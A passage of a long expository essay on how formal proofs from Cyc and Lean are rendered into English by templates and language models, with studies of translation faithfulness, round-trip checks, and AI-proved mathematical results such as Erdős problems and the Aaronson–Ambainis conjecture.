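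One of their published examples, about what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, departs slightly from the program's reasoning. The explanation is that a reaction between ionic reactants is a metathesis reaction, in which the reactants exchange partners, so this is one. The program first had to establish that both compounds were ionic, but that step is missing from the text. A chemist will supply the fact without noticing. But if someone were investigating why the system had misclassified a different reaction, the text would omit the step most likely to contain the error.

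Careful people make mistakes when they restate formal rules by hand. Barker and colleagues describe their informal version of the metathesis rule as faithful, but it introduces two products, I3 and I4, and then assigns both sets of parts to I3, so that I4 has none. They presumably made this mistake when preparing the figure, since the program named the right products.

Matuszek and colleagues made a similar mistake with a rule about catalysts. Their predicate "catalyst" takes the reaction as its first argument and the substance as its second. Their English version of one constraint reverses this order, with chlorophyll first and a photochemical process second. Neither mistake affected a program, but both appeared in published papers by people who knew the formal languages well.

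Generated English is less prone to slips of this kind, because nobody writes a separate sentence for each rule. If a template reversed the arguments of "catalyst", every sentence using the predicate would be wrong, and somebody would probably notice. But a less obvious fault, such as a misleading "typically", would also appear everywhere.

Hand-written text can even conceal an error in the knowledge base. SRI's engineers mistakenly encoded a rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would know is false. Chemists on the team reviewed the system's English output. If one of them had found a sentence stating this rule and corrected only the template, the explanation would have become true, but the program would have kept reasoning from the false rule. With Cyc, correcting the sentence without distorting other sentences would require correcting the assertion.

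Cycorp's approach also suits a large knowledge base better. SRI had about 150 chemical laws to cover, whereas Cyc had nearly 15,000 predicates and more than 2.2 million assertions. Writing templates for Cyc's predicates was a lot of work, but far less than writing English for every rule would have been.

Length was a bigger problem in the examination than it would be in normal use. UT-Austin blames some of the lost marks on the rules of the experiment, which did not allow readers to start with a short explanation and ask for more. Sixteen pages are hard to get through on paper, but a proof view could put the same material in closed branches beneath a half-page summary. This would help only if Cyc selected the right material for the summary, and in the pilot its filters could not yet do so reliably.

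### Cycorp's claims of auditability

In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp later promoted Cyc to businesses partly by describing its reasoning as auditable. This claim is easier to defend for Cyc's records than for the English it generates.

The records contain most of what an auditor would want. Cyc keeps its justifications from the inference itself, so the auditor sees a proof that Cyc actually found. Assertions have explicit truth values and contexts, and an asserted argument includes who entered the assertion and when. If Cyc refused someone a loan, an auditor who could read CycL could trace the refusal to a particular rule and ask the person who entered it why it was there.

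Even these records may have gaps. According to Witbrock and colleagues, the inference engine includes more than 700 specialised reasoners for common kinds of sub-problem. If a justification shows a reasoner's result as a single step, the auditor has to trust that reasoner or examine its code. A proof also contains only the arguments for its conclusion, so the auditor would have to look elsewhere for any that Cyc rejected.

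An auditor who reads only the English also relies on whoever wrote the templates and on the presentation rules Cyc uses to choose which branches to open. The Halo professors' approval of the chemistry in Cyc's explanations is mildly encouraging, but they were not comparing the text with the proof. The proof view partly addresses this by making the formula available beside its paraphrase. An auditor could have a CycL specialist check the English for the few rules on which a refusal depended, along with their truth values and microtheories, without translating the whole proof.

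## Language models as translators of formal proofs

Cyc's templates can mislead, but they are fixed, so anyone who inspects a template knows how Cyc will word every assertion that uses it. A language model writes each sentence afresh, one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit the text before it based on patterns learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Most researchers who translate formal mathematics into ordinary prose, which they call informalisation, now use language models to do it.

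### Fluent prose with no fixed links

Huang conceded that PROVERB's output was tedious compared with a textbook. Language models have largely solved that problem because they were trained partly on textbooks. They introduce variables where a mathematician would, vary their sentences and indicate where an argument is going.

One advantage of older programs, such as Felty and Hager's, over language models is that anyone could trace a sentence back to the rule that produced it. A model may put five lines of a proof into one sentence or spread one line over three, and it keeps no record of which lines each sentence came from. It may also write two different texts when run twice on the same proof.

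A model can also print reasoning that is in no line of the proof. The older renderers could omit steps or word them badly, but a program that works only from rules and templates has nothing else to draw on. A model has read a great deal about dogs, and might write this about Rex:

> Rex is a dog. Dogs have fur and nurse their young, so Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional. Assuming that Rex is not exceptional, Rex is warm-blooded by default.

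Fur and milk appear nowhere in the derivation. Few readers would suspect this, because the sentence about them is true and replaces a duller one.

The risk is probably greatest for famous theorems, because the model was trained on standard proofs of them. Given the short Lean proof about triangles with two equal angles, a model could easily write out Euclid's argument instead of translating the Lean proof. The text would be correct, and it would reassure a reader who knew Euclid's proof.

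### What a line of Lean leaves out

A model also has to guess at information missing from the text of a Lean proof. Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, each of which changes the proof state, which is made up of the current hypotheses and the goal still to be proved. Lean displays this state to the person writing the proof, but the file contains only the tactics.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows the difference. In Lean, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The first tactic introduces r₁ and r₂, with a = r₁ + r₁ and b = r₂ + r₂. The second states an intermediate goal, that a + b = (r₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + r₂), and three rewriting tactics prove it. The final tactic supplies r₁ + r₂ as the number that makes a + b even. One of the rewriting tactics is "rw [h1, h2]", which substitutes using hypotheses h1 and h2. A reader can't tell from this command what the formula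 looked like before or after the substitution.

*Herald* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) translates Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, into English to create training data for programs that translate prose into Lean. The dataset pairs about 44,000 proofs and several hundred thousand statements with English versions. The model was given the proof state before and after every step, translated each proof line by line, and then combined the lines into a whole. Because models had trouble relating a step to the goal, the prompt also included human-written explanations of the logic behind each type of tactic.

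The model also often made up English versions of definitions it hadn't been given, which spoiled the translations of theorems that depended on them. Gao and colleagues sorted all the statements by what they depend on and translated the most basic ones first, so that each later translation could use the earlier ones. This should prevent most of the inventions, but if the model gets a basic definition wrong, it will repeat the error in every statement that depends on it.

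Gao and colleagues also had a model deliberately omit some conditions when rewriting statements, because textbooks often leave out requirements that readers will take for granted, such as that a function is continuous. A program trained on such examples will handle real textbooks better. But anyone who used the rewritten English to find out what Lean had proved would infer a stronger theorem than the one in the library.

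Five doctoral students in mathematics reviewed sample translations over six rounds, and Gao and colleagues turned their complaints into more than a dozen principles for the prompt. They concluded from case studies that the English proofs faithfully follow the strategy of the formal ones, though in more detail than a person would give and with some notation copied from Lean. Case studies can show that the method often works, but they don't give an error rate.

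### Templates with slots

An error rate is available for a later system, which puts some of the old machinery back. Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, describe a method in which a rule-based program chooses the form of each sentence and a language model fills in the content. It has five stages:

1. A model writes an English explanation of every definition and theorem in Lean and Mathlib, starting with the most basic. This is the premise library.
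2. A program extracts the tactics, the proof states and the theorems used from the Lean proof.
3. For each step, the program picks a template, and a model fills in its slots.
4. The program works out which steps belong to the proof of which intermediate goal, and arranges them in a tree.
5. A model condenses the step descriptions into a proof, one branch of the tree at a time.

The rewriting command in the proof about even numbers gets the template "By using [assumptions], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." If the command had used a library theorem instead of hypotheses, the first slot would be for theorems, and the model would receive the theorem's English explanation from the premise library. The model still chooses the words for each slot, but it can't leave out the original formula or the reason for the change.

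The last stage is recursive. In the proof about even numbers, the three rewriting steps all serve the intermediate goal, so the model first condenses them into a short proof of that goal. It then combines that proof with the opening and closing steps. This way, the model never has to handle more than one part of the argument at once. But it can rephrase, merge or drop anything it receives, so the finished text no longer has the links that the templates provided.

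Hattori and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, for both the slot-filling and condensing stages. They allowed more randomness in the condensing stage to make the prose more natural. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Grading 1,242 steps

Hattori graded 1,242 of the step descriptions, taken from 38 proofs in undergraduate calculus. A description counted as untranslated if it contained Lean notation, as misinformation if it had an error of logic or content, as insufficient if it was unclear or lacked something necessary, and as unnecessary if it was padded. A description with several faults counted only under the first of these categories that applied. The figures are percentages of all the steps.

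| Templates | Premise library | Correct | Misinformation | Insufficient | Unnecessary | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 89.05 | 5.15 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 0.40 |
| yes | no | 83.09 | 8.05 | 4.51 | 3.46 | 0.89 |
| no | yes | 53.95 | 2.50 | 18.80 | 24.40 | 0.40 |
| no | no | 53.22 | 3.54 | 18.44 | 24.48 | 0.32 |

Templates helped far more than the library did. With both, 89% of the descriptions were correct, against 53% with neither. The library added about six percentage points when the model had templates and almost nothing when it did not, presumably because a slot labelled "theorems" gives the model an obvious place to put the explanation. With templates, adding the library corrected 123 descriptions but made 51 correct ones incorrect. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the model's output varies from run to run.

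With the library present in both cases, adding templates cut the share of steps with insufficient information from about 19% to 1.5%, but raised the share with misinformation from 2.5% to about 5%. Hattori and colleagues explain that without templates the model wrote less about particular variables, hypotheses and theorems, so it had fewer chances to make errors. A step such as "We simplify the expression" has few details that could be wrong, but it tells the reader almost nothing.

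The trade-off still looks worthwhile, because the share of steps with wrong or insufficient information fell from about 21% to under 7%. But wrong information is more harmful than insufficient information. A reader who meets a vague sentence knows that something is missing and can look it up, but has no such warning when a specific sentence is false. The 38 proofs averaged about 33 steps, so even the best version contained an average of between one and two false descriptions per proof.

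These are one person's judgements, and the line between insufficient and merely brief is hard to draw consistently. The method also takes a lot of preparation, because somebody has to write templates and examples for every kind of operation a tactic can perform.

### A score that misses invention

Hattori and colleagues tested the finished proofs differently. The test used 17 proofs from a calculus textbook, which they had translated into Lean by hand, keeping the structure as close as they could. They listed each textbook proof's key points, such as the variables it introduces, the theorems it cites and whether it argues by contradiction. They then checked how many of these the generated text captured, giving half a mark for partial success.

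The recursive method fully captured 87 of the 108 key points, partly captured 11 and missed 10, for a score of 0.857. When the model condensed all the step descriptions in a single pass, the score was 0.833. The two methods look nearly equal, and the better one left about a fifth of the key points incomplete, wrong or absent.

Four of the 17 single-pass texts contained reasoning that was not in the original proof, serious logical faults, or both, but Hattori and colleagues found no significant problems of this kind in the recursive texts. They attribute the difference to the amount of material the model has to handle at once, which seems plausible, though 17 proofs is a small sample.

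The score barely reflects this difference because it measures whether key points are present in the text, so an invented argument lowers it only if it displaces one of them. The key points came from the textbook, not the Lean proof. The two proofs were deliberately similar here, but for other theorems, a model that ignored the Lean proof and reproduced the textbook's would score very well.

One of the single-pass texts proves that the greatest lower bound of the positive real numbers is 0. The proof has to show that the bound is at least 0 and at most 0. The text shows that it is at most 0, then combines this with "the prior conclusion" that it is at least 0, which appears nowhere earlier. A reader can easily fill this gap, because the text has already established that 0 is a lower bound. In a longer proof, readers might assume they had missed something and carry on.

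### Infinitely many primes, line by line

Hattori and colleagues also applied their method to Mathlib proofs that were not written with a textbook in mind. One proves that for any natural number n there is a prime p ≥ n, which implies that there are infinitely many primes. The left column below gives the Lean proof in words, and the right column the corresponding part of the generated English.

| | Lean proof | Generated text |
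|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1, if there is one | Let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 |
| 2 | n! + 1 is not 1, because n! is positive | The same, but before p appears |
| 3 | p is prime, by a lemma that needs line 2 | p is prime by definition |
| 4 | Assume that p ≤ n | Suppose that p < n |
| 5 | p divides n!, because p is positive and p ≤ n | p divides n!, because p ≤ n |
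| 6 | p divides 1, because it divides both n! and n! + 1 | p divides the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1 |
| 7 | This is a contradiction, because no prime divides 1 | The same |
| 8 | So n ≤ p | So p ≥ n |
| 9 | p is the prime required | The same |

Moving line 2 is an improvement. Lean's smallest-factor function returns 1 for the input 1, so the Lean proof can define p first and rule out that case afterwards. In English, "the smallest prime factor" implies that such a factor exists, so it helps to show first that n! + 1 is greater than 1.

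At line 3, the Lean lemma states that a number's smallest factor above 1 is always prime. If that factor had a smaller factor above 1, the smaller one would also divide the original number. The generated text has already called p a prime factor, so its version of line 3 states only the trivial fact that the smallest prime factor is prime. Line 5 of the text omits the condition that p is positive, which any reader can supply.

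Line 4 contains the only change to the logic. To prove n ≤ p by contradiction, the generated text makes the natural assumption, p < n. The Lean proof makes the weaker assumption that p ≤ n, which is all that the lemma about factorials in line 5 needs. Refuting p ≤ n shows that p is strictly greater than n, so the Lean lines prove more than the theorem claims. Someone who wanted a prime strictly above n could take it directly from the Lean argument, but would think that the English version didn't prove there was one.

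Immediately after supposing that p < n, the text continues "Since p ≤ n", which is true but oddly weak. That phrase is probably left over from the Lean proof. Writing the strict inequality is an easy mistake for people to make too, since it also appears in Hattori and colleagues' own summary of the Lean proof.

The text passes most of the tests of faithfulness. It has the same strategy, intermediate results and dependencies as the Lean proof. But this is among the best-known proofs in mathematics, and a model could have written most of the text without seeing any Lean. Success here is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on an unfamiliar theorem.

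### A missing condition and an invented reason

Three other examples from Hattori and colleagues contain more serious faults. The first is a theorem that the interior of a closed ball is the open ball with the same center and radius. The closed ball is the set of points at distance at most r from a point x, and the open ball excludes the points at distance exactly r.

The English translation omits the Lean theorem's requirement that r is not 0. Its proof treats all r ≥ 0 as one case, although the argument needs a certain distance to be positive, which fails when r is 0. The translation also places the theorem "in a metric space", which is any set with a sensible notion of distance, but the Lean proof multiplies points by numbers, which is possible only in a more special kind of space. In a metric space with just two points, one unit apart, the closed ball of radius 1 around either point contains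 both points and is its own interior, while the open ball contains only one. The translated theorem is therefore false, although the Lean original is true.

The cause may be much the same as with Cyc's microtheories. The formal statement refers to a space E without describing it, because Lean files usually declare such spaces once, earlier in the file. A translator given only the theorem has to guess what kind of space E is, and "metric space" is a reasonable guess for a theorem about distances.

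The second example is Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides. One step of the proof requires 2ab to be non-negative, which is true because a and b are the lengths of two sides and lengths are never negative. Lean's proof of this step is the single word "positivity", a tactic that finds such arguments automatically but doesn't record them in the file. The generated text contains a different reason, that 2ab is non-negative because "it appears multiplied by sin γ", where γ is the angle between the two sides. That doesn't follow, since a negative number can also be multiplied by a sine.

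The conclusion is true and the rest of the proof holds, so a reader who skims the text would not be misled. But a reader who finds the invalid step might well conclude that the Lean proof has a gap, when the error exists only in the English. The same text also swaps the descriptions of a and b, placing each side opposite the wrong corner. This does no harm here because the formula is symmetric in a and b.

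In the third example, a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model added an unnecessary step. The Lean proof uses the fact that a certain set of numbers has an upper bound, and the model added that the set's least upper bound is at most 1. This follows from the premises, but the Lean proof never uses it.

In the first two examples, the formal text omitted something that English prose normally includes. An older renderer would have printed "by positivity", which would have puzzled the reader. The model wrote a complete sentence, like one in a textbook, so it had to supply the missing content.

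### The write-up of Erdős Problem 728

The question was confined to textbook exercises until 2026, when AI systems began to solve open problems and deliver the solutions in Lean. Mathematicians wanted to know how the proofs worked. An early case was Problem 728 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The solution shows that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n.

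Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives the readable account and is unusually open about how it came about:

1. Kevin Barreto obtained an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The first attempt solved only one reading of a vaguely worded problem, so Barreto asked the model to extend it to the reading that people on the website's forum had settled on.
2. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, turned the new argument into a Lean proof on 6 January 2026.
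3. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it, which produced a second Lean proof.
4. Nat Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from the second Lean file.
5. Sothanaphan rewrote parts of the result, added the relevant literature and checked everything by hand.

ChatGPT wrote much of the text. Sothanaphan checked it to the standard of a journal submission and linked to the ChatGPT conversation so that others could read the drafts. The account describes the simplified proof, not the Lean proof that first settled the problem.

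In outline, the argument turns the question into one about adding a number m to itself in base p, for each prime p. The more often the addition carries a digit, the more easily the required divisibility holds. For small primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries or cause one other kind of problem. When M is large, there are fewer of these bad values than numbers in the range, so at least one value of m works.

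The write-up is useful to someone interested in the Lean proof because a table at the end matches each of its 14 lemmas to the formal file. Three of the lemmas have no separate counterpart in Lean, where the same reasoning appears inside the proofs of larger results. The write-up also cites a standard inequality from probability theory in one line, while the Lean file proves it through several lemmas. A mathematician could reconcile both differences.

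A third difference is that the write-up changes the proof. Lemma 8 bounds how many numbers in a range leave certain remainders on division, and Lemma 9 is a simpler bound that follows from it. The Lean proof uses Lemma 9, but the write-up uses Lemma 8 directly. Sothanaphan kept the unused lemma in the text, with a two-sentence remark that the Lean file uses it. The remark shows readers exactly where the text differs from the derivation, which no renderer from PROVERB onwards did for its own changes.

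The table works only at the level of lemmas, so a sentence inside a proof could still differ from the Lean without anyone noticing. Checking a proof to journal standard means asking whether each step is correct, not whether the Lean file contains it. The write-up also has long appendices with stronger results, which Sothanaphan worked out with ChatGPT. The table lists no Lean counterparts for these, so they rest on Sothanaphan's checking. A reader who knows only that the paper presents a Lean proof might not notice which results a machine has checked and which it hasn't.

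### When the Lean proof was better than the prose

A case from March 2026 shows why it matters to work from the formal proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) solved Erdős Problem 650. ChatGPT wrote a draft proof, and Aristotle formalised the argument in a Lean file of 1,116 lines. The three mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a step in ChatGPT's draft was wrong. The error was worrying, and also confusing because Lean had already accepted the formal proof.

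The faulty step had to assign each number in a set a pair of its multiples, one from each half of an interval, so that no two numbers received the same pair. ChatGPT's assignment sometimes gave two numbers the same pair. To find out how the Lean proof could be correct, van Doorn and colleagues translated it back into ordinary mathematics. They found that Aristotle had detected the problem and replaced the assignment with one that worked. The new assignment sorts the numbers into three types and uses a different rule for each.

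If they had not checked ChatGPT's draft, they could have published a wrong proof of a true theorem and accurately stated that Lean had verified the theorem. It would also have been natural to treat the draft as the readable version of the Lean proof, since the Lean proof came from it.

The three mathematicians avoided the problem in their final paper by writing the exposition themselves, using Aristotle's assignment and cutting the original proofs to about half their length. A tick marks each statement that has a formal proof in Lean. The ticks don't apply to the shortened proofs beneath the statements, which are the mathematicians' own versions.

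### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

People who had no part in finding the proof wrote the readable account of a more important result. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that if a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, then some variable has a substantial influence on its value. They had shown that this would settle a question about quantum computers, because an ordinary computer could then imitate a quantum one on most random inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential variable until the polynomial in the remaining variables was almost constant.

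PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, published on 6 November 2026, announced that the conjecture had been proved. PSI, short for Physical Superintelligence, is a startup whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof during the third day and then improved the result twice. Lean accepted both the first complete proof and the final version.

PSI published a paper, the Lean code and a post for general readers. The post explains the conjecture by comparing the polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. For experts, the main readable account is a separate exposition by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the quantum result in August. According to PSI, the four had been reading PSI's proof, had sent comments and were writing a shorter version. They presumably worked mainly from the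 paper, which is far easier to read than the Lean code.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recommended the exposition two days later as the place to start for anyone who wanted to go deeper. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the mathematician Jim Halverson also checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Halverson helped lead the PSI project, so that check was not independent.

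This is very strong support for the theorem itself. Lean checked every step, and the argument made sense to specialists, which also makes it unlikely that the formal statement differs from the conjecture. It is weaker evidence that the exposition accurately records the machine's proof. The four experts wrote a shorter version for their colleagues, and such a version may merge steps, substitute neater arguments and put the ideas in a better order. None of these checks compared the exposition with the Lean code. Few mathematicians will mind, because they want to know why the conjecture is true, but a researcher studying how the AI system reasons would need PSI's own files, and perhaps the version from the third day.

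The first serious misreading was of the theorem's statement, not its proof. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only a quantum advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which most researchers had not expected to exist. It does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which depends on a hidden repeating pattern. PSI's post includes the theorem's conditions, but they were lost when someone shortened it further, much as "by default" was lost from the one-sentence version of the Rex proof.

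### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Such careful accounts take time, and the number of proofs is growing faster than the number of people who can explain them. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) links to a three-hour lecture on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The lecture explains where earlier attempts got stuck and how a new construction by the AI gets around the obstacle, but it ends before the soundness analysis, one of the main parts of the proof. Experts were still working on written accounts, which Aaronson hoped would be easier to understand than the AI's own.

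Length makes the task harder still. The Lean file for Problem 650 has 1,116 lines, and three people could read enough of it to find out what Aristotle had changed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

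A 300-page account of that proof, at 40 lines a page, would have one line of prose for every 1,450 of the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean. Most of what it left out would be routine, like the primitive steps beneath a Nuprl proof. But a person or model would have to decide which parts contained the ideas, and very few readers could tell whether the choice was right.

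## Ways to check a rendering against its proof

The surest way to check a rendering is to read the whole derivation beside it, but nobody will do that for 17.4 million lines of Lean. Other methods take less work. A program can translate the text back into a formal proof, or the renderer can link every sentence to the formal steps behind it. Authors can write in a restricted English that a proof checker reads directly. People can also read the text and judge it.

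### Translating the text back

In a round-trip check, a language model translates the English proof into Lean, and Lean checks the result. An invalid step in the English should have no valid Lean version.

The five faulty texts about Rex each fail one of the five demands of faithfulness, so they give a rough idea of what such a check can find. It should catch the text that calls the conclusion certain, because no prover can derive certainty from a default rule. It should also catch the inference that most mammals are warm-blooded. But the other three texts would pass. The proof works whether "Rex is not exceptional" came from a test or from a lack of evidence. The text with the misplaced "then" passes because "Rex is a mammal" still follows if the prover has an extra assumption it doesn't need. The argument through a rule about dogs passes because it is valid. A round trip can therefore test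 the statement and the validity of the steps, but not the standing of the premises, the dependencies or the identity of the proof.

An invalid step can also get through if the translator doesn't follow the text's argument. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, discuss the competition problem of showing that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are whole numbers that add up to 12. The written proof adds 13 to the expression to get (a+1)(m+1)(c+1). This product is largest when its factors are equal, so the maximum is 5 × 5 × 5 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof instead tries every value from 0 to 12 for each number, up to 2,197 combinations.

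For problems like this one, the system's prompt advises the model to ignore the original proof and enumerate the cases. That is sensible if the aim is a proof that Lean accepts, but the result can't be used to check the prose. Lean would have accepted the enumeration even if the written proof had given a nonsensical reason for making the factors equal.

### Is it the same theorem?

Even the statement needs its own check, because Lean can't verify that a formal statement means the same thing as the English. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two differ by having eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that it was well formed in Lean, and if two language models each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

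The most successful of the eight, an agent that ran GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that were accepted as faithful. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and a majority confirmed 54 of them as real errors.

One of the errors concerns the textbook's statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version looks like a literal translation, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

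Feedback from Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. A model that keeps revising its output until Lean accepts it may also change the meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted about 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced without tools. Two other runs of recent models reviewed the 54 rejected translations more closely and classed only 4 as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were due to the judge's mistakes or defective textbook statements.

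Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the share of rejections that are real errors:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Here e is the share of translations that are wrong, m is the share of wrong ones the judge accepts, and f is the share of correct ones it rejects. If m and f are both 10% and 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the translations the judge rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% of translations are wrong, that figure falls to 8%. The same arithmetic applies to any automatic check on renderings. About 5% of the best step descriptions that Hattori graded contained misinformation. If a judge with these error rates checked them, only about a third of those it rejected would actually be wrong.

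Checking a rendering is easier in one respect, because the original Lean statement is available for comparison. A program can try to prove that the original and the back-translated statement imply each other. Any two theorems trivially imply each other if the prover can prove each on its own, so Zhang and colleagues also required each proof to use the other statement. They tried this method on 183 pairs of accepted translations and certified 113 as equivalent. The prover couldn't settle the other 70, so a failure to certify doesn't mean that two statements differ.

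Translating the text back into formal language also misses some mistakes. A renderer might turn Mathlib's A⁻¹ into "the inverse of A", which a translator would turn back into A⁻¹. The result would match the original, but an English reader would assume that A has an inverse.

### Following the argument sentence by sentence

PISTIS, the system that Mao and colleagues built to formalise Euclid's *Elements*, is designed to preserve the argument as well as the theorem. It splits the written proof into short pieces and requires the Lean proof to meet five conditions, which differ from the five demands on a rendering.

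| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, joined in order, make up the whole written proof | program |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes a single claim, along with any assumptions it states | expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each claim and assumption means the same as the English | expert |
| Order | The claims appear in the same order in the Lean proof | program |
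| Citation | Any proposition that a piece cites appears earlier in the Lean proof | program |

PISTIS first writes a Lean outline with one unproved goal for each claim. A language model then proves the goals in order, without changing the outline. If an automatic solver can't prove a goal within 30 seconds, the model breaks it into smaller lemmas. If that fails too, PISTIS can try to prove that the claim is false.

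The short proof by reflection of Euclid's theorem about two equal angles would fail these conditions, because nothing in it corresponds to cutting down the longer side. The conditions therefore test whether steps are present and, to a large extent, whether the proof is the same one. They test dependencies less well, because the citation condition only requires a cited proposition to appear earlier. Mao and colleagues have tools meant to ensure that the proof applies the proposition in the right place, but the solver can still fill in its own steps between claims. They describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

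PISTIS works well as a check on prose. In 92 propositions from a modern translation of Euclid, it found 50 gaps and two wrong citations. One of the wrong citations is for a step that cuts a line in half, but it points to the proposition about halving angles. PISTIS also refuted an AI-written proof that wrongly claimed an angle was a right angle.

Most of this method could work in reverse to check a rendering. A program would split the text into single claims, translate each into Lean, and look for it among the lines of the derivation. "Dogs are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional" would match no line of the Rex derivation, which would expose the substituted proof. Somebody would still have to confirm that each formal claim means the same as its sentence, which is the original problem in pieces small enough to judge one at a time. The approach has a track record only in Euclidean geometry,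 where the proofs are short, and checking a long proof this way would take a great deal of expert time.

### False alarms and silent corrections

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks the often imperfect proofs that students write for a university linear algebra course. It splits each proof into small steps, translates each step into Lean and tries to prove it. A model then translates the Lean back into English so that the student can see how LeanSide interpreted each step. This model is not given the student's own words, so it can't copy them. A check on renderings should likewise hide the original derivation from the model that translates the text back into Lean.

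In 23 sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, of which experts judged 56 fully correct. LeanSide wrongly marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another four as incomplete. In some cases its prover couldn't establish a valid step, and in others the student hadn't stated the size of a matrix. LeanSide used fast models to avoid making students wait, and Guo and colleagues expect stronger ones to raise fewer false alarms. The error rate per step was about 4%, but the proofs averaged more than eight steps, so LeanSide rejected at least one step in many correct proofs. A failed round trip is therefore fairly weak evidence that a text is wrong.

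A successful translation back into Lean can also mislead. The experts found that LeanSide had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 wrong ones, a rate about eleven times as high for wrong steps. In 12 cases it silently corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose, because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise, even though the prompt had told the model to preserve students' mistakes. These students wrote their own prose, so the rates may differ for rendered proofs. But if the pattern is the same, translating back is least reliable for wrong sentences, which are the ones the check is meant to catch.

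LeanSide also verified some steps for the wrong reason. One student learned from comments in the Lean code that a step held only because both sides were zero, which was not the argument the student had in mind. In another proof, the prover justified an intermediate step using the final conclusion.

Students were quite good at noticing when LeanSide had misrepresented one of their steps, and agreed with the experts on 83% of these steps. They tended to miss the ones with a green mark because they looked first at the steps with error messages.

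### Text that unfolds into formal steps

Translating a rendering back into formal language is largely unnecessary if the renderer keeps the links between its sentences and the formal steps. Fiedler's P.rex could explain a step in more detail when a reader asked why it followed. Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller have turned Lean proofs into documents where readers can click on a sentence to unfold the argument behind it.

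Links of this kind could expose all five faulty texts about Rex. Clicking on the conclusion would open line 8, which contains the words "by default", and clicking on the supposed test result would open line 6, an assumption. Clicking on "Rex is a mammal" would open lines 1 and 3, neither of which depends on that assumption. The remark about most mammals and the rule about dogs would not link to any line of the proof. In the proof of Heron's formula, a reader who unfolded "positivity" far enough would find that 2ab is non-negative because a and b are, not because of the sine mentioned in the English text.

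As with Cyc's proof views, though, few readers will click on a sentence they already believe, and those who do have to understand what they find. A link only shows which step a sentence is supposed to describe, and a sentence written by a language model may still describe that step wrongly. The link does make the mistake much easier to find, since the reader compares one sentence with one step instead of a page with a file.

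A display that lets readers expand a proof can't show more than the stored derivation contains. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that let users open up a proof one step at a time. One of them, Evonne, can start by showing the conclusion connected directly to the axioms and then let users reveal the steps in between.

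The tools offer several kinds of proof. An "elimination proof" gets from the axioms to the conclusion by removing one term at a time. Each removal may stand for several inferences, which users can't unfold because the proof doesn't contain them. A more detailed proof comes from a log of the inferences that one of the reasoning programs made. Alrabbaa and colleagues showed both to 10 people who often worked with this kind of logic. Six found the elimination proof easier to understand, though it gave them less to check. One found the detailed proof easier, and three saw no difference.

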